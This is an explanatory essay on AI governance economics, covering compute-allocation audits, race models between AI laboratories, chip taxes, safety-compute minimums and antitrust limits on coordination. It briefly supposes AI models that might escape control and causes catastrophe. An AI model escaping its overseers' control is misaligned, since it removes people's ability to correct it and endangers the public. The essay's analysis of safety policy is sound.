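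Larsen and Dean's November 2026 method covers all of a company's compute. Each company would log every job run on its chips, recording the type of work, who ran it, which chips it used and for how long. The company would sort the jobs into research, serving customers, internal use of models, and monitoring, and link each job to any others it started. It would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent hours on an H100.

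AI classifiers and human reviewers would decide which jobs improve capabilities. Work that serves both safety and capabilities, such as training from human feedback, would count entirely as capability research. The company would publish the totals with an estimate of the error, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify the totals. Larsen and Dean want the company to report through a channel where false statements carry penalties, such as its financial disclosures.

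Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96 percent of the time. If the fraction were 2 percent, a single report would have a 45 percent chance of including one, and a year of reports would almost certainly include one. This assumes readers can recognise capability research from a description.

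Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use very little compute as negligible when they draw the boundary. This makes the accounts much simpler and is usually harmless. But the human-feedback method changed the industry while using much less compute than training GPT-3 did, so an audit of compute can miss an important idea that takes little compute to test.

Lifland says auditors must establish that the compute they can see matches the company's stated allocation and that the company has no hidden compute. Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method is strong enough to verify a slowdown when companies have good reasons to misreport. They estimate that with additional measures auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even then, but they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

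If the 6 percent is a share of all compute, the method suits some rules much better than others. Under a 15 percent ceiling on capability compute, a company might actually be using 21 percent. By Gan's square-root relation, its research would then go 18 percent faster than the rule intended, but still far slower than full speed. A 25 percent minimum for safety compute would guarantee 19 percent.

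The shares of compute that now go to safety are smaller than the margin of error in an audit. Anthropic's safety research gets 6 percent of its research compute, which is only about 3.6 percent of all its compute. An auditor whose estimate could be off by six percentage points couldn't tell whether the company had doubled its safety research or stopped it. Auditors could enforce a ceiling on capability research, or a large minimum for safety, more reliably than they could confirm a modest increase from present levels.

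## Why competing developers choose less safety than a society would

A company that moves chips from capability research to safety research bears the full burden of slower progress and lost customers, while the lower risk of catastrophe benefits everyone, including its rivals. The growth models leave this problem out, and that omission was Shulman's main objection to them. The problem would exist even if auditors could perfectly measure the share of compute each laboratory devotes to safety.

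### Two developers and one catastrophe

Suppose two laboratories will each be worth $1 trillion if no catastrophe happens. Each devotes 5 percent of its research compute to safety, and at that share its models have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys both laboratories. The risk elasticity η is 0.5. Moving another percentage point of research compute to safety costs a laboratory $1 billion: $250 million from delayed profits and $750 million from losing customers to the faster rival.

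A laboratory should add safety compute until the next point costs as much as the loss it prevents:

cost of a point = η · (δ(s)/s) · value at stake.

Here s is the safety share in percentage points and δ(s) is the chance that this laboratory causes the catastrophe. At 5 percent, the right-hand side is 0.5 × (0.01/5) × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, so neither laboratory has a reason to raise its safety share further.

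Someone who owned both companies would count a loss of $2 trillion, which doubles the value at stake. They would also ignore customers who switched between the two, which cuts the cost of moving a percentage point of compute to safety to a quarter. The ratio of the value at stake to that cost is therefore eight times as large. With this elasticity, the best share for safety grows with the ratio to the power 2/3, so it rises fourfold, from 5 to 20 percent.

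| What each laboratory takes into account | Safety share of research compute | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|
| Its own loss, and customers who switch to the rival | 5 percent | 2 percent |
| Both companies' losses, and customers who switch | 7.9 percent | 1.6 percent |
| Its own loss, if no customers switch | 12.6 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Both companies' losses, if no customers switch | 20 percent | 1 percent |

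If both laboratories raised safety's share of compute from 5 to 20 percent, each would lose $3.75 billion from delay and gain $10 billion from the lower risk. If only one did, it would lose $15 billion and gain only $5 billion, while its rival would be $16.25 billion better off. Both therefore stay at 5 percent, even though each would prefer that both move to 20.

At $10 million a life, the deaths of 340 million Americans would cost society $3,400 trillion, 1,700 times what the two companies would lose. A planner would therefore want more than half of each laboratory's research compute to go to safety, unless the next percentage point cost the public over $100 billion in delayed benefits. Someone who expects AI to end most deaths might think it does, because more than 8,000 Americans die every day and a single day's delay would then cost over $80 billion.

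### More rivals and bigger prizes

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known race model. In it, each team has some capability and gives up part of it for safety. The team with the most capability left wins. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is the chance that no disaster follows.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, meaning the chance of avoiding disaster, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. It will want to do so if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)·s, where e measures how much it hates losing to this rival. The leader can therefore choose safety of at most Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.3 and e at 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With the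 same lead and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If the teams are equally capable, they choose no safety at all. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* summarises the result by saying that it can be rational for each team to cut safety, even though this makes a calamity likely and nobody wins if one happens.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the larger the fraction each puts into speed. Past a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). In *The Suicide Region*, Tan uses a similar argument to explain why the United States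 and China are both accelerating despite acknowledging the danger.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the race with a model of three laboratories in the same 18-month takeoff period as before. Safety gets a fixed 5 percent of compute, so the laboratories choose only how much of the rest to use for capability research. Each laboratory considers only a third of the hazard it creates, and one with a year's head start has 2.5 times a rival's odds of winning a commercial prize.

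A racing laboratory accepts another month's delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π.

N is the number of laboratories (three), r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ is the advantage from a month's lead (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). The total is 8.3 percent, of which the prize contributes 7.5 percentage points. If the laboratories set one common research share to maximise their joint value, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent.

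| Situation | Capability research, share of all compute | Length of takeoff | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| They choose one common share | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |
| They choose one common share, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7 percent | 30 months | 47 percent |

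The 50 percent in the first row is an assumption, because Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would pick that figure. The model therefore isn't evidence that real competition is this intense. It does imply that if laboratories behave this way, discounting and shared danger alone can't explain their speed. The amount of extra risk attributed to the prize depends on whether the prize is removed first or second. Removing it first closes 91 percent of the gap between the race and the common share, while removing it second closes 39 percent. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, these figures are 69 and 20 percent.

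The research shares are extremely low partly because the model leaves out the revenue laboratories would earn from customers along the way and the people who would die waiting for better medicine. Under those assumptions, a 69-month schedule would suit the three companies, but a planner for society could want a faster or slower one.

The choice also depends on the number of laboratories. Two laboratories would devote 11 percent of their compute to research, with a 53 percent risk, while four would devote as much as they could, with an 81 percent risk.

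### When rivals can restrain each other

Laboratories in these models choose once and can't react to each other later. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's threshold model can observe each other and change speed at any time. Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 15 percent, and safety advances half as fast as capabilities can. If the hazard beyond the safe level is constant, the outcome depends on its size:

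- Below 2.5 percent a year, the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing.
- Between 2.5 and 10 percent, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.
- Above 10 percent, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing regardless of the danger no longer is.

The first cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β) and the second is (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress and α and β are the two effects on profits. Between the two cutoffs, the firms prefer pacing but lack confidence in each other. But at a hazard of 2 percent a year, they would race despite an 18 percent chance of disaster over ten years, because they consider only their profits. A leader far beyond the safe level may keep racing at any of these hazards, because safety would take too long to catch up.

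Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 1 and 4 percent. In Gan's model, by contrast, laboratories respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the improvement in most of the cases tested. The results differ partly because Gan's laboratories commit to one research share for the whole period, so none can slow down on condition that the others do.

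The models also differ on the effects of secrecy. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams that know more about each other's capabilities can take greater risks, since a follower then knows how much safety it must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress is the problem, because a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival notices and responds. Their model seems closer to the situation of laboratories that release AI models every few months, and it supports letting outside evaluators see those models before release.

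A little experimental evidence suggests that people's safety choices depend on what their rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players tended to match their opponent's previous choice between safe and unsafe development. They chose unsafe development less often when the private risk was highest, though the estimate was too noisy to rule out no effect. A laboratory game is weak evidence about companies with shareholders, but the matching fits the idea that one developer's restraint or recklessness can spread to others.

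### Customers, liability and the uses of a lead

Safety sometimes helps a developer compete for recruits and customers. In his November essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which recruits who choose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. He says customers sometimes have the same effect. In the two-laboratory example, if customers cared enough about safety to cancel out the $750 million lost on each point, the safety share would rise from 5 to 12.6 percent. But customers can reward only what they can observe, and they notice a model that deletes their files more easily than one that might escape control in two years.

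Liability has a different limit, which is that a company can't pay more than it is worth. A $1 trillion laboratory that caused $3,400 trillion of harm would pay for less than a thousandth of it, and would pay nothing if the disaster also destroyed the courts. The threat of lawsuits therefore works better as an incentive to prevent accidents small enough for the company to pay for in full.

A careful laboratory in the lead also has to consider who would replace it. Suppose only the winner's models can cause a catastrophe, with a 1 percent risk if the careful laboratory wins and 5 percent if a careless rival does. If the careful laboratory has a 60 percent chance of winning, the total risk is 2.6 percent. More safety work could halve the risk from its own models, but if that work lowered its chance of winning to 45 percent, the total risk would rise to about 3 percent. The extra work reduces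 the total risk only if it lowers the laboratory's chance of winning by less than about 7 percentage points. This argument is much weaker if the rival's models are just as dangerous when it comes second.

In Gan's model, every laboratory adds to the danger, so restraint by one helps, but much less than a common rule. If one of the three laboratories cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of its compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a credible commitment by one firm would make others slow down. In Gan's baseline, rivals don't respond to a small cut.

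A large lead lets a laboratory choose more safety, as the Δ/e formula shows, but the laboratory has to race to get that lead. Amodei admits that being ahead helps Anthropic influence other companies but also accelerates the field.

### Anthropic's acceleration as evidence

In September 2026, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down, his own company, Anthropic, had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, by METR's estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speedup on the main benchmark index at 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

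The race models would predict this. A company can sincerely believe that everyone should slow down and still judge that it would lose too much by slowing down alone. But the evidence is fairly weak. Most of the year METR measured came before Amodei's essay, and Anthropic has since delayed training its next model. METR also measured how fast the models improved. If AI makes researchers more productive, that rate could double with no change in how the company divides its compute. Nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have gone without rivals, so we can't tell from the figure how much competition sped it up.

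Faster progress isn't direct evidence of high risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, although METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### A tax on chips

As Gan points out, Jones ends his 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI, should fund safety research. Such a tax would both make compute more expensive and raise money, and these effects should be considered separately.

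Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study the effect of the price. Developers buy compute and split it between safety and performance, and better performance improves their chance of winning. A developer's odds of avoiding disaster are

A · X_s^α · p^(−θ), with p = B · X_p^β.

X_s and X_p are the compute used for safety and performance, p is performance, A and B are constants, and α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute. θ measures how much harder a more capable model is to make safe. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies a developer's odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). For identical developers, more expensive compute therefore raises safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

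Suppose α and β are both one half and a developer has a 10 percent chance of causing disaster. If cheaper chips let it double the compute it uses for both safety and capabilities, the chance rises to 13.6 percent when θ is 2 but falls to 8.5 percent when θ is 0.5. So whether a tax helps just by raising chip prices depends on how quickly safety gets harder as models improve, which nobody has measured well. Jensen and colleagues checked their results numerically at many parameter values but didn't prove them.

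In their model, the effect of a subsidy depends on its size. A huge subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can afford both performance and safety. A modest subsidy can make disaster more likely, even when it goes to a somewhat more careful developer, because its rivals may neglect safety to keep up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. A chip tax could therefore have opposite effects in two industries that differ only in the number of competitors.

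*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, one author's summary of the 2023 paper, suggests that changing prices alone isn't especially promising. A discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better, because they could then get cheaper compute only by being safer.

The revenue from the tax is a stronger argument for it than the small slowdown it would cause. The world invests nearly $1 trillion a year in AI chips and data centres, so a 10 percent tax on all of it would raise at most $100 billion, about the sum that Jones considers straightforward to justify. A laboratory with a fixed budget would buy 9 percent fewer chips, which would slow its capability research by about 5 percent under Gan's square-root relation.

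Developers might also cut their own safety work in response to publicly funded research. In the two-developer example, if that research lowered each developer's risk by a fifth, each would reduce its safety share from 5 to 4.3 percent, and nearly a third of the improvement would disappear. A required minimum safety share would prevent that.

### Compute minimums and common limits

A safety minimum applies to every company, so none falls behind its competitors by complying. But if the rule doesn't limit capability research, companies can divert chips from serving customers and race harder on capabilities. The table compares rules in Gan's model, including the combined rule from the earlier comparison with risk ceilings.

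| Rule | Capability research, share of all compute | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| One laboratory limits research to 10 percent | 10 percent there, 46 percent at the others | 68 percent |
| Every laboratory gives safety 25 percent | 75 percent | 54 percent |
| Every laboratory limits research to 10 percent | 10 percent | 52 percent |
| Every laboratory gives safety 25 percent and research 7.7 percent | 7.7 percent | 16 percent |

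The 25 percent minimum for safety loses much of its effect because capabilities research takes up all the compute that safety doesn't use. The model overstates this, since real companies need revenue from customers, but the result supports the AI Futures Project's decision to pair its safety minimum with a minimum for customers.

On 29 September 2026 Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) signed the White House accord on superintelligence, agreeing to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, and doesn't set a share of compute for safety or limit capability research. Gan concludes that it could lower risk by improving safety work but would not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from moving fast.

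Another way to remove the incentive is to share the results. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also give the findings to foreign rivals and anyone else who wanted them.

### Agreements and antitrust law

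Companies could instead agree to slow down, but an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly is the kind that antitrust law exists to prevent. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

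The companies' interest in coordination doesn't show whether its critics or its supporters are right. In the two-developer example, each laboratory gains $6.25 billion from a joint move to 20 percent, so a company that cares only about profit would ask for coordination too. In the UChicago Harris account, Bueno de Mesquita likewise says that calls for industry-wide rules need not come purely from public-minded restraint. The public can still benefit from an agreement that suits the companies, provided it covers only safety and the pace of research. An exemption broad enough to cover prices or customers would invite the abuse that critics expect.

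Existing antitrust law may allow some agreements between companies. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which qualifying research ventures and standard-setting are judged case by case on their effects on competition. Safety standards fit that description better than a cap on research does. Having Congress or a regulator set the cap seems cleaner, because companies would then be obeying a law and wouldn't need to agree with each other. It would also let someone other than the leading companies choose the level of the cap, as Karpf wants.

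A national rule still leaves foreign developers free to race. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, the two governments could sustain restraint without trusting each other's motives, as long as both saw the danger as large enough and could detect a breach quickly. A data centre is hard to hide, but what its chips are working on is much easier to conceal. The longer a secret project could run unnoticed, the more tempting it would be to start one.
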